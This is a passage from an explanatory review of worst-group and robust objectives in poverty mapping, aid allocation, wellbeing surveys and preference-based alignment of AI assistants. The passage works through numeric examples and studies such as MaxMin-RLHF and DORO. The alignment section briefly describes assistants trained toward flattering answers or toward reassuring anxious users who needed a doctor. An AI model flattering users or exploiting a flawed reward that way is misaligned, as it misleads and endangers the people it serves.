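The national result also hid regional failures. When the researchers trained the model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, it found 94% of the poorest quarter of areas in Western Province but only 46% in Northern Province, which had suffered from armed conflict. Errors were also about 11% larger in the third of areas that differed most from their neighbors than in the third that differed least. The first group includes both poor areas with richer neighbors and rich areas with poorer ones. Giving the model information on how each area's satellite data differed from its neighbors' had almost no effect.

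### Accurate predictions and good allocations

A program with a fixed budget must identify who falls on each side of the cutoff. For example, a program that can help only two of four villages must identify the two poorest.

| Village | Actual wealth | Model X's prediction | Model Y's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| D | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

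Model X's largest error is 0.6 and Model Y's is 3.0. If each village is a group, a worst-group objective selects X, and so does average-loss training. But aid based on X would go to A and C, while aid based on Y would correctly go to A and B. Y's error about village D does no harm because D's actual and predicted values are both far above the cutoff.

The same problem arises when a developer looks for the most damaging change in a population. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) describes an emergency room with two types of patient. Outcomes for the first type are hard to predict, but these patients almost never need intensive treatment, which is scarce. Outcomes for the second type are easier to predict, but these patients' needs vary a lot. DRO based on prediction error gives extra weight to the first type, because the model is least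 accurate for them. But a day with many patients of the second type is much harder for the hospital than a day with many of the first.

CVaR and similar reweighting objectives also assume that each person's loss doesn't depend on who else is in the population. This assumption fails when aid is allocated by ranking applicants for limited places. Suppose a program has 100 places and ranks an applicant 90th. If 20 needier people also apply, the applicant drops to 110th and gets nothing, although the model's prediction for that person hasn't changed. Ren and colleagues therefore consider whole groups of applicants together, and allow both the mix of groups and the mix of people within each group to change.

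They tested this with American census data, treating each state as a separate allocation problem. In one task, a planner with a limited number of places used predicted incomes to choose whom to help. They searched for the population shift that most reduced the predictions' accuracy and for the one that most damaged the allocation, measured against a planner who knew everyone's true income group. On average, the first shift did only 14% as much damage to the allocation as the second, so a planner who checked robustness by accuracy alone would have greatly underestimated the possible damage.

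Their search is approximate, so the true worst case could be worse. They also looked for weaknesses in already trained models and did not test whether training against the right shift leads to better allocations. The worst shift depended on details of the program, such as whether each person cost the same to help, so a developer would need to know how the program will use the predictions before deciding which shift to protect against.

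### Better predictions or more screening

An agency that wants to find more of the worst-off could also look at more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare this with improving the model. In their setup, a model ranks people by predicted need and the agency screens as many as it can, starting with those who appear neediest. Write s for the share of the population it screens, and V for the share of the worst-off it finds. The model's accuracy is R², the fraction of the variation in outcomes that its predictions explain. The prediction-access ratio is

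$$\frac{V(s+\Delta,\; R^2) - V(s,\; R^2)}{V(s,\; R^2+\Delta) - V(s,\; R^2)}$$

A ratio of 2 means that a small expansion of screening finds twice as many additional people as an equal increase in R². The agency should then expand screening unless that costs more than twice as much as the improvement in prediction.

Suppose an agency wants to find the poorest 20% of people and can screen 20% of the population. If outcomes and prediction errors are normally distributed and R² is 0.25, it finds about 44% of them. Raising R² to 0.35 would increase this to 49%. Screening 30% of people instead would increase it to 58%, a gain about 2.5 times as large (before rounding).

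For small improvements in this model, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group makes up between 3% and 50% of people, and the agency screens no more people than the target group contains. The reason is easiest to see when capacity is very small. An agency that can screen only 1% of people will miss at least four-fifths of the worst-off 5%, even with perfect predictions.

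Better prediction is most valuable when the model is either no better than chance or almost perfect. In the first case, a little information helps a lot, provided the agency can screen a reasonable number of people. In the second, further improvement removes the last mistakes if the agency can screen exactly as many people as it needs to find.

The researchers checked these results using German employment records on 274,515 jobseekers who became unemployed between 2010 and 2015. Their model predicted how long each spell of unemployment would last. Its R² was only 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening 10% of jobseekers found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers,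 compared with the 15% or so in the target group.

A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer cases than the full model. An office could make up the difference with a little more screening, and caseworkers could understand the tree.

These figures don't show who the missed people are. If the office finds three-quarters of the long-term unemployed, the quarter it misses is nearly 4% of all jobseekers, and many of them could belong to one hidden group whose need the model underestimates. More screening will eventually reach such a group even if no one has labeled it, but the members the model ranks near the bottom will be among the last reached. The analysis also assumes that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm beyond its cost.

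The case for reaching more people depends on how much priority the very poorest should get. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cash transfer program using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. The planner could pay $100 to more households, or spend $13 per household on surveys to learn who was poor. When the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, expanding the program slightly usually did far more good than expanding the surveys slightly. After allowing for costs, the planner should expand both together.

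The answer changed when the researchers gave more weight to poorer households, using a formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. Better information then did more good than a larger program over much of the range they examined, and the planner should spend much of the early budget on surveys. Under this objective, money does far more good when it goes to the very poorest households than to those just below the poverty line, and the planner needs data to tell them apart.

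## Do these objectives protect minorities among the users of AI assistants?

In experiments, worst-group objectives can raise a minority's approval of an AI assistant's answers, but most of the users were simulated, and an answer that people approve of doesn't always leave them better off. The strongest guarantee so far covers only groups that the assistant can recognize.

### How one reward can favor the majority

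Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After training a language model to imitate good answers, they ask people to choose between pairs of its answers. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Finally, they adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

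Suppose 90% of users slightly prefer brief answers (A) to detailed ones (B), while the other 10% strongly prefer B. The table shows how much each group values each kind of answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.640 |
| Answer B | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.675 |

If people always choose the answer they value more, A wins 90% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to everyone's choices scores it 2.2 points above B. If the starting assistant gives each answer half the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, the trained assistant's odds of giving A are e^(2.2/0.5), or about 81 to 1. The minority gets the answer it wants about 1% of the time. Even the average value to users is lower than if everyone got B, because the comparisons don't record that the majority barely cares which answer it gets.

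In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a single reward model predicted the choices of two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

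### Inferring the groups

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, looks for groups in the choices themselves:

1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each person to the model that best predicts their choices.
3. Refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments settle.
4. Train the assistant, at each step raising the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

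In the example, if the rewards matched the table and there were no penalty, the assistant would end up giving A 29% of the time. Both groups would then average about 0.665.

The method needs no demographic labels, but it does need a record of which comparisons came from the same person. It also assumes that people fall into a chosen number of groups with distinct tastes, and inferring groups has the risks described earlier.

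A less obvious assumption is that rewards are comparable across groups. Adding 0.3 to both of the minority's values would not change any of its choices, but the assistant would then give A 65% of the time instead of 29%. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) handles a similar ambiguity between objectives by assuming that a known baseline assistant earns the same expected reward on each. This assumption makes the calculation possible, but it can't be tested with comparisons.

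Chakraborty and colleagues trained an assistant with MaxMin-RLHF on 60 simulated users, split evenly between two groups. After four rounds, the method had assigned every user to the correct group. GPT-4 then compared the trained assistant's answers with the starting model's, according to each group's tastes. For one pair of groups, the trained assistant won 57.5% and 60.0% of the time. An assistant trained with a single reward won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time when one group was ten times as large as the other, and 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal. The equal split is the fairer comparison because the MaxMin-RLHF groups were also equal. Against that baseline, MaxMin-RLHF raised the lower of the two win rates by 5.5 points for this pair and by 0.8 and 2.9 points for two other pairs. These gains could be due to chance, because with only 50 test prompts each win rate has a standard error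 of about seven points.

MaxMin-RLHF also works less well when the worst-off group is small, because it learns each group's reward from that group's data alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested this with simulated preferences about movie reviews. The minority's average score fell from 0.673 when it made up 20% of the data to 0.590 when it made up 1%. The paper's alternative method, which learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data, scored 0.725 at 20% and 0.687 at 1%. On math problems, the alternative did much better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority's share was 5% but slightly worse when it was 20%. *MPO* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF also takes a lot of computation and can be unstable, since it trains several reward models and balances competing goals.

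### Using known groups

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) assumes that each comparison comes with a group label. Its method trains the assistant without a reward model, directly making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. As in group DRO, groups with higher losses get more weight. The prompt also includes the label, so the assistant can answer each group differently but needs the label whenever someone uses it.

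The test used a small language model, Gemma-2B, and survey questions about topics such as politics and religion from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Over five runs, robust training reduced the highest loss for any country and raised the lowest accuracy, compared with ordinary training. But the "preferred" answer was whichever one was most popular in the country, so the test could not show whether the method helped people who disagreed with most of their compatriots.

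In simulations, robust training also helped when the groups were equally large but had different preferences, a case where giving small groups more weight has no effect. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn.

Like group DRO, this training can focus on a group with little room to improve. Here that may be the group whose members disagree most with each other. If they split evenly between two answers, no model can bring their average loss below 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a group in which 90% agree. Measuring regret instead of loss would avoid this problem.

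### Training and choosing answers without group labels

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, prepare for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. They assume that the new preferences are within a set distance of the old ones. One version of their method, KLDPO, weights each comparison by

$$e^{(\text{loss} - \text{average loss})/\tau}$$

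With τ = 0.3, a comparison with a loss of 0.8 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 0.2. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, KLDPO scored 0.75 on an instruction-following test, while ordinary preference training scored 0.62, but it did worse on a reasoning test, scoring 0.36 rather than 0.44. These benchmarks don't measure how well the assistant serves different users. In a more relevant simulation, the training preferences mostly rewarded text expressing fear. As the test preferences shifted toward anger, ordinary training did much worse, while the robust versions remained stable.

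Without labels, robust training can't satisfy two groups who want opposite answers to the same prompt. Suppose the developer in the example minimizes the average loss on the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss. The best model then predicts that A and B are equally likely to win, since favoring either answer raises the loss for people who prefer the other. The assistant keeps giving each answer half the time, as it did before training. The minority averages 0.50, which is better than 0.10 but far below 0.90.

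Another approach leaves the trained model alone and changes how it picks an answer. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several candidates, collect ratings for each, and choose the one with the highest value of

$$-\frac{1}{c}\log\left(\text{average of } e^{-c \times \text{rating}}\right)$$

A larger c gives more weight to low ratings. Suppose nine people rate one answer 9 and a tenth rates it 2, while all ten rate another answer 8. The first answer has the higher average, 8.3, but with c = 1 its value is 4.3, below the second answer's 8. The formula is a form of DRO, in which the unfavorable distribution gives more weight to dissatisfied raters.

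Zou and colleagues compared their method with choosing the candidate that had the highest estimated average. On the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed most, one version of their method raised the average human rating from 7.62 to 8.34. The average for the worst tenth of prompts rose from 6.10 to 7.60. This worst tenth is measured across prompts rather than people, so the same users could still be dissatisfied every time.

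Collecting several human ratings for every candidate answer isn't practical in everyday use, so the researchers also estimate disagreement by rewording an answer and measuring how much its reward changes. This estimate is useful, but it identified only 64% of the prompts in the most disputed fifth.

### A guarantee for every named group

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the assistant give different answers to different groups and compare each group's result with its own best. They measure the shortfall by distortion:

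$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{group's average value under its best fixed mix of answers}}{\text{average value the group actually gets}}$$

A fixed mix gives everyone the same answers with the same probabilities. If the assistant always gives A, distortion in the example is about 1.05 (0.675/0.64) for the whole population but 9 (0.9/0.1) for the minority.

Distortion arises because comparisons show which answer people prefer better than they show how much they prefer it. Suppose someone who values one answer more than another by d chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where a higher β means more consistent choices. An answer's margin is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. For small differences in value, the margin grows at a rate of β/2 per unit of value. For a difference of a full unit, it is only (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1). The ratio between them is

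$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^\beta + 1}{e^\beta - 1}$$

This ratio limits how much more a slight preference can count, per unit of value, than a strong one. It is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.07 when β is 4, and 5 when β is 10. In the example, B narrowly wins when β is 4, because people in the majority often pick B by mistake while people in the minority rarely pick A. When choices are perfectly consistent, A wins 90% of the time.

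Earlier researchers had shown that this ratio is the best possible limit on distortion when everyone gets the same mix of answers. Brodkey and colleagues achieve the same limit for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Their algorithm keeps a mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. After the user compares two answers, it updates the mixes for all of those groups. Training separately for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each, since 20 groups can have about a million combinations.

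With enough comparisons, no fixed mix would be much more popular within any listed group than what its members already get. As in multi-group learning, adding groups to the list weakens the guarantee only slightly, but the guarantee is weaker for small groups. When nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the assistant is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Serving groups differently can work better than any compromise because the assistant doesn't have to trade one group's preferences against another's. If the majority gets A and the minority gets B, the average value is 0.72, compared with 0.675 for the best fixed mix, and the lower of the two groups' averages is 0.70, compared with 0.665 for the best compromise.

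Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, then measured results on people left out of training. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents and people who worked from home.

| | Average worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 |
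| Same learned mix for everyone | 1.28 |
| Each coffee equally often, with no training | 1.12 |

The reduction from 1.28 to 1.08 is clear, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.25 for the difference. The overall average also improved, rising slightly. But serving the coffees at random, with no training, achieved 1.12, so most of the improvement over the shared mix came from avoiding harm that the shared mix caused. The researchers also chose the groups by judgment after exploring the data. Because the simulated choices were perfectly consistent, the theory provided no guarantee in this test. The result was similar with β = 4, at 1.09 against 1.27.

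The assistant must know who belongs to each group during training and in use. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that it could get this information from users' settings, instructions and saved memories. A hidden group gets no guarantee of its own, and guarantees for the listed groups may not help it. Suppose three equally large types of people all want A and get no value from the alternative. One listed group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. If only type 2 gets A, each listed group gets half of its best possible value, but types 1 and 3, who make up two-thirds of people, get nothing.

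### Does approval show that people are better off?

"Welfare" in the coffee study is a taste rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That is reasonable for coffee, where enjoyment is most of what matters. But when someone asks an assistant about debts or an illness, the outcome is most of what matters, and people usually compare answers before they know what the outcome is.

A worst-group objective could make this problem worse for the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a minority of users are anxious about their health and rate reassurance higher than advice to see a doctor. If they give the lowest ratings of any group, the objective will push the assistant to reassure them more. Those who needed a doctor would be worse off, even though their group's score had improved.

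Approval still partly reflects quality. In a second study, Brodkey and colleagues had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 play sixteen kinds of people and rate six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The two incorrect answers were rarely rated highest, so learning from the ratings steered the system away from errors. But a language model did the rating, and people may not notice mistakes on harder questions.

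None of these studies randomly assigned people to differently trained assistants and asked about their life satisfaction months later, which would be a better test.

### Robustness and overoptimization

A reward model only approximates what people want. If developers train an assistant too hard to maximize the model's score, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, treat overoptimization as another name for distribution shift and call DRO a natural solution. They report that their robust method beat earlier ones on mixtures of preferences absent from its training.

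But preparing for different users doesn't necessarily correct a mistake in the reward. If every rater prefers flattering answers, reweighting the raters still produces a reward that favors flattery. Xu and colleagues treat exploitation of the reward as a separate problem and leave it to future work.

Using several reward models could help if they make different mistakes. Zou and colleagues combined three, giving more weight to whichever scored an answer lowest. The best version of this method beat choosing by the average score on 296 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36. But the same three models both chose and judged the answers, so a mistake that all three share might not show up in this result.

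Worst-group training may also increase the risk of overoptimization for small groups. MaxMin-RLHF focuses on raising the lowest group reward, and when that group is small, its reward is also the least accurately estimated. Mukherjee and colleagues guard against this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward, so that training favors answers less when their scores are based on little data.

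## Whom do these objectives still miss?

Worst-group and robust objectives rely on recorded scores, so they can miss people whose scores are too few, wrong or absent. They can also prioritize people who only look badly off because of chance or a faulty record. Better optimization doesn't solve these problems. Most remedies involve how researchers collect data and what people can do when a system fails them.

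### Very small groups

Suppose a government surveys 10,000 people in 100 equal groups. Every group has the same true average life satisfaction, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. Each group's average comes from 100 people, so its standard error is 2/√100, or 0.2. The lowest of 100 such averages will typically be about 2.5 standard errors below the true value:

$$2.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

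The planner would find a "worst-off" group half a point below the rest, even though all the groups are equally well off. If the government gave this group extra help and surveyed it again, its average would probably rise by about half a point even if the help did nothing.

Small groups are the most likely to rank last by chance. Suppose half of the groups have 25 respondents and half have 175, so their standard errors are 0.4 and 0.15. The lowest small group will appear about 0.9 points below its true value, and the lowest large group only about 0.3.

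*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the same error affects comparisons of a model's accuracy across groups. The measured gap between the best and worst groups is too large on average, even when the model works equally well for all of them. A developer who retrains the model to close a gap that isn't real may make it less useful for everyone.

Their remedy is to measure the variance between groups instead of the gap, because sampling noise adds a known amount to it:

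$$E[\text{variance of measured averages}] = \text{variance of true averages} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

In the example with equal groups, the measured averages have an expected variance of 0.04. This equals the squared standard error, so subtracting it leaves zero. Analysts often estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their data, which adds about another 0.04 of noise here. Lum and colleagues subtract that too. On a standard income dataset, differences between groups were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures but not under the corrected one.

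This correction helps to show whether groups differ, but not which one is worst off. To identify the worst-off group, statisticians often pull each group's average toward the overall average, more strongly when its standard error is large. If the true averages have a variance of 0.04, the estimate for a group with 100 respondents keeps half of its measured gap from the overall average, but the estimate for a group with eight respondents keeps only about 7%. If the smaller group were truly one point worse off than average, its estimated gap would typically be about 0.07. The method avoids false alarms mainly by assuming that small groups are like everyone else. Some analysts leave small groups out, which Lum and colleagues warn may marginalize them further.

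Choosing between policies can produce the opposite error, making a small group look better off than it is. Suppose 20 policies are equally good for a group, and the planner estimates the group's score under each one from 25 people. The policy with the highest estimate will seem about 0.75 points better for the group than it is. With 400 people per policy, the overestimate would be about 0.19 points. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, describes this as overfitting. Researchers have often collected less data on minority groups, so a model that looks fair to these groups in training can still be systematically biased against them.

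The best reply is to collect more data on the groups that could be worst off. Cousins shows that the accuracy of a worst-group objective depends mostly on how precisely researchers have measured disadvantaged groups, and proposes sampling in rounds until the results identify a nearly optimal choice. In the example with 100 equal groups, bringing every group up to 400 respondents would take 30,000 more interviews. Researchers could instead interview 300 new people in each of the ten lowest-scoring groups, for a total of 3,000 interviews, and rank those groups by the new answers alone. The lowest group would then appear only about 0.18 points below the truth. If a group has fewer than 300 members, researchers could try to interview all of them. This smaller plan could still miss a badly off group whose first-round score was too high by chance.

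### Mistakes that look like hardship

Suppose 1% of respondents would score their lives at 9 but read the scale backwards and answer 1. This lowers the population average by only 0.08, but these people make up a fifth of the apparent worst-off 5% and could make up all of the apparent worst-off 1%. In that case, a planner who maximized the average for the apparent worst-off 1% would be designing policy for people who are in fact very happy with their lives.

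Hashimoto and colleagues recognized that false records with high losses can easily resemble a minority group. They left open whether any method could both be fair to hidden groups and resist bad data.

Zhai and colleagues first tested robust training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. On the 5,049 original training records, it was less accurate and much less stable than average-loss training. They then removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, and robust training became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training got only slightly worse, but robust training got much worse.

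The flipped labels are good evidence because the researchers knew they were wrong. The removed records are weaker evidence. Many could belong to real people who didn't behave as the model predicted, and removing a fifth of the data because it is hard to predict makes the task easier even if those records are correct.

Their proposed method, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), ignores the very highest losses at each training step:

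1. Sort a batch of training examples by loss.
2. Set aside the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Compute the robust objective on the rest, and adjust the model to reduce it.

Write L(t) for the loss of the person who ranks a fraction t of the way down from the highest loss. For the worst-off-share average (CVaR), the trimmed objective is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\epsilon)} \int_{\epsilon}^{\epsilon+\alpha(1-\epsilon)} L(t)\,dt$$

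With 1,000 people, ε = 1% and α = 5%, DORO drops the ten people with the highest losses and averages the losses of roughly the next 50. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

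Trimming improved both objectives on all three datasets, but only the two gains on COMPAS and the CVaR gain on CelebA clearly exceeded the margins of error. On COMPAS, the trimmed methods barely beat average-loss training. The researchers also used group labels to choose the settings.

The people with the highest losses, whom DORO ignores, may be a real group. On CelebA, ignoring 0.5% of the data gave the best worst-group accuracy, and the smallest group made up about 0.8%. If that group had the highest losses, DORO would ignore more than 60% of its members at this setting, and all of them at 1%, which the researchers also used. Zhai and colleagues point out that DORO doesn't delete any data, so a record ignored at one step can count at the next. This helps people whose losses are high only briefly, but if a group's losses stay the highest, DORO ignores the group at every step and the objective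 does nothing to lower its loss.

Trimming also weakens the formal guarantee. The proven limit on the worst group's loss can't be lower than

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. If 4% of people have a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0, σ is at least 0.2. With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the limit is then about 1.2, which is higher than any possible loss.

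Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's algorithm has no proof that it gets close to the best solution. They offer a method with such a proof for linear models with certain convex losses. It replaces some of the averages used in training with estimates that a small share of false records can't move far. The limit on its error grows with the square root of that share, so cutting the contamination to a quarter halves the limit. But the method protects against shifts in people's characteristics, not against hidden groups. For these models, its robust objective is the average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients, so it gives no special weight to people the model serves badly.

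No method can fully separate false records from a small real group using one set of scores. A method that can ignore any set of false records making up 1% of the data can also ignore a real group of that size with the same scores. A second measurement can separate the two. For example, a survey team could call back its lowest-scoring respondents. People who misread the scale would probably change their answers, while most people in hardship would not.

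When developers measure losses repeatedly, they can limit the effect of any single measurement. In the language-model experiment by Chen and colleagues, the measured loss for coding briefly jumped to about 30 times its usual level. Coding's share of training rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high after coding was no longer the worst area, because group DRO calculates each new set of shares from the last. Chen and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the shares from scratch at each update and capping each measurement at a set multiple of the recent median. A lasting change still affects the shares, because the median eventually moves too.

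### People who are not in the data

Reweighting can make a recorded person count for more, but it can't add someone who isn't in the data. If the lowest recorded score is 4, no reweighting can produce an average below 4, however many worse-off people the survey left out. Some of the missing people may have left because the service treated them badly, and others may never have been recorded. The Sri Lankan poverty maps, for example, used records from two mobile phone operators. Algama and colleagues warn that these records may poorly represent people who have no phone, share one or use another operator, and that averaging in their neighbors' records doesn't correct the omission.

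An uncertainty set based on Wasserstein distance can include outcomes that nobody reported. In the earlier population, 95% of people score 7.0 and 5% score 5.0, for an average of 6.90. Suppose the survey missed 1% of the full population, who all score 3.0. Including them has the same effect as moving 1% of people down by an average of 3.9 points, so the true population is at a distance of 0.039 from the recorded one. A planner who allows for that distance has formally covered the missing people.

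But as with policies A and B earlier, allowing for this distance usually lowers every policy's worst-case average by the same amount. The ranking doesn't change, so a planner who maximizes the average has no more reason than before to help the missing group.

The protection also rests on assumptions that the planner can't check. Kido's method requires every combination of recorded characteristics in the new population to occur in the original one. If a trial recorded age but enrolled nobody over 60, the method can't give a guarantee for that age group. The new population must also lie within the distance the planner chose, and the planner can't tell whether it does without outcomes from that population.

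A planner who knows how many people are missing can at least report how much they could change the results. If the survey missed 1% of the population and scores run from 0 to 10, the population average must be between 6.83 and 6.93. The average for the worst-off 5% could be anywhere from 4.0 to about 5.0, so the missing people could lower it by a full point. Researchers would have to find and survey them to learn how they are doing.

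### Groups whose wellbeing is mismeasured

Women generally report higher life satisfaction than men, but also more depression, anxiety and pain, according to the review *Two paradoxes in women's well-being* (Kaiser, Muggleton and colleagues, 2025). They also earn and own less. A worst-group rule applied to men and women would tend to prioritize men when the indicator is life satisfaction, and women when it is pain or worry. The pattern varies between countries, and recent surveys in Europe and the United States suggest that women there no longer report higher satisfaction.

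One possible explanation is that men and women use the scale differently. Montgomery (2022), in *Reversing the gender gap in happiness*, tested this with survey data from 102 countries. Respondents rated their own lives and those of fictional people described in short vignettes. One vignette described a single man of 25 with few friends, half the median income and worries about losing his job. In a post on a World Bank blog, Montgomery reports that women rated the fictional lives about 0.04 points higher than men did, close to the gap in ratings of their own lives. When Montgomery put all the answers on a common scale, the gap reversed, and women were slightly less satisfied than men.

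A worst-group rule prioritizes the group with the lower score, however small the gap. A difference of 0.04 points is too small to matter for most purposes, but under this rule, a difference that small in how people use a scale can decide who gets priority.

Some researchers doubt that vignettes are comparable, because respondents may differ in empathy or fill in missing details from their own lives. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, therefore added questions with the same right answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. They found that the answers of about 3,350 online workers roughly followed a simple pattern:

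$$\text{reported score} = a + b \times \text{score on a common scale}$$

A person with a high a generally gives high numbers, and a person with a high b uses more of the scale. Removing differences in scale use and random response errors reduced the variance in reported wellbeing by more than half.

Errors this large would make it hard to identify the worst-off individuals. Suppose reported scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and half of the variance is unrelated to actual wellbeing. The 5% of people with the lowest reported scores would average about 4.1 points below the mean in those scores, but only about 2.1 points below in actual wellbeing. The 5% who are actually worst off would average about 2.9 points below. The planner would overestimate the hardship in the tail and send some of the help to the wrong people.

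Comparisons between groups may be more reliable, because averaging cancels out many individual differences. Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use varied much more within demographic groups than between them. Adjusting for these differences barely changed how life satisfaction related to demographic characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. Montgomery's finding is compatible with this, since even a small correction can reverse a gap of 0.04.

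There are two reasons for caution. Demographic groups agreed closely on questions with average answers near 70 out of 100, close to the average for life satisfaction, but diverged on questions with averages near 55. The worst-off score well below 70, so differences in scale use may matter more for them. The adjustment also covers only habits that apply to all questions, and these account for about three-fifths of the variation in scale use.

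Adjusting for scale use doesn't help if people are satisfied because they expect little. Kaiser and colleagues discuss this explanation for women's higher job satisfaction, but find no consensus on what causes the overall pattern. Someone who has learned to expect low pay may be satisfied with it, in which case their score is accurate but a poor guide to what they need.

A planner can reduce this risk by using several indicators, such as life satisfaction, pain, income and housing, and investigating any group that does badly on at least one. This causes a few more false alarms. In the example with 100 equal groups, four independent and equally noisy indicators would make the lowest of the 400 results appear about 0.6 points below the truth instead of 0.5. Several indicators also help when one leaves out a whole type of hardship, as the Sri Lankan index did with urban poverty.

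Rewarding officials for raising the lowest score can make measurement worse, because a score is often easier to raise than people's wellbeing. If officials persuade a 5% minority to report one point more, the population average rises by 0.05, but the worst-group score can rise by a full point. Officials could also redraw the groups. If they merge 500 people who average 4.0 with 500 who average 7.0, the merged group averages 5.5. The worst-group score can then rise by as much as 1.5 points without any change in people's lives. (CVaR for individuals would not change, since it doesn't depend on group boundaries.)

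Groups may also have a reason to understate their wellbeing. If one group averages 4.8 and another 5.0, and the whole budget goes to the group with the lower average, the second group can get the budget by reporting an average of 4.7.

### Safeguards outside the objective

A survey can oversample a small group by interviewing more of its members than its share of the population would suggest. A group that makes up 0.4% of the population supplies about eight of 2,000 respondents. If researchers interview 400 of its members instead, the standard error of the group's average falls from 0.7 to 0.1. They then give each member less weight in the national average so that the group doesn't distort it. But researchers can oversample only groups they know about and can locate.

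Agencies can also collect more group labels, but only with people's consent. Algama and colleagues point out that a phone operator's permission to use its records doesn't show that subscribers agreed to let researchers estimate their poverty. They call for agreements that limit the purpose of the analysis, restrict access, set rules for keeping data, and prohibit surveillance and commercial profiling. Some people will decline to give a label, perhaps for fear of discrimination, but an agency can still publish combined results for them, which might reveal that they are doing badly.

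Independent auditors should check the results with data that wasn't used to choose the model or policy. Otherwise they may repeat the planner's overfitting. They should also set the groups and questions in advance, so that officials can't pick the most flattering ones, and list the groups that are too small to assess instead of dropping them.

A complaint channel can reach people whom no survey covers. Algama and colleagues suggest using poverty maps to guide survey visits and outreach, then using recent household evidence and community advice to decide who gets aid. People should be able to appeal, and no household should lose support only because of a low model score. Nobody has evaluated this process in Sri Lanka. But the people in most need may not know about the program or may be afraid to complain, so an agency shouldn't take a lack of complaints as proof that all is well. Outreach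 matters most where the data is thin or the model is known to fail.

A minimum guarantee, such as a right to emergency shelter or basic medical care, protects a person however small their group is. Nobody has to choose α or work out which group is worst off. The guarantee should depend on facts that officials can check, such as income or having nowhere to sleep. A guaranteed minimum life-satisfaction score would be easy to game, and it might be impossible to deliver for people with an illness that no policy can relieve. The guarantee should also be easy to claim without an address, a phone or an official record, because people who lack these are often missing from the data.
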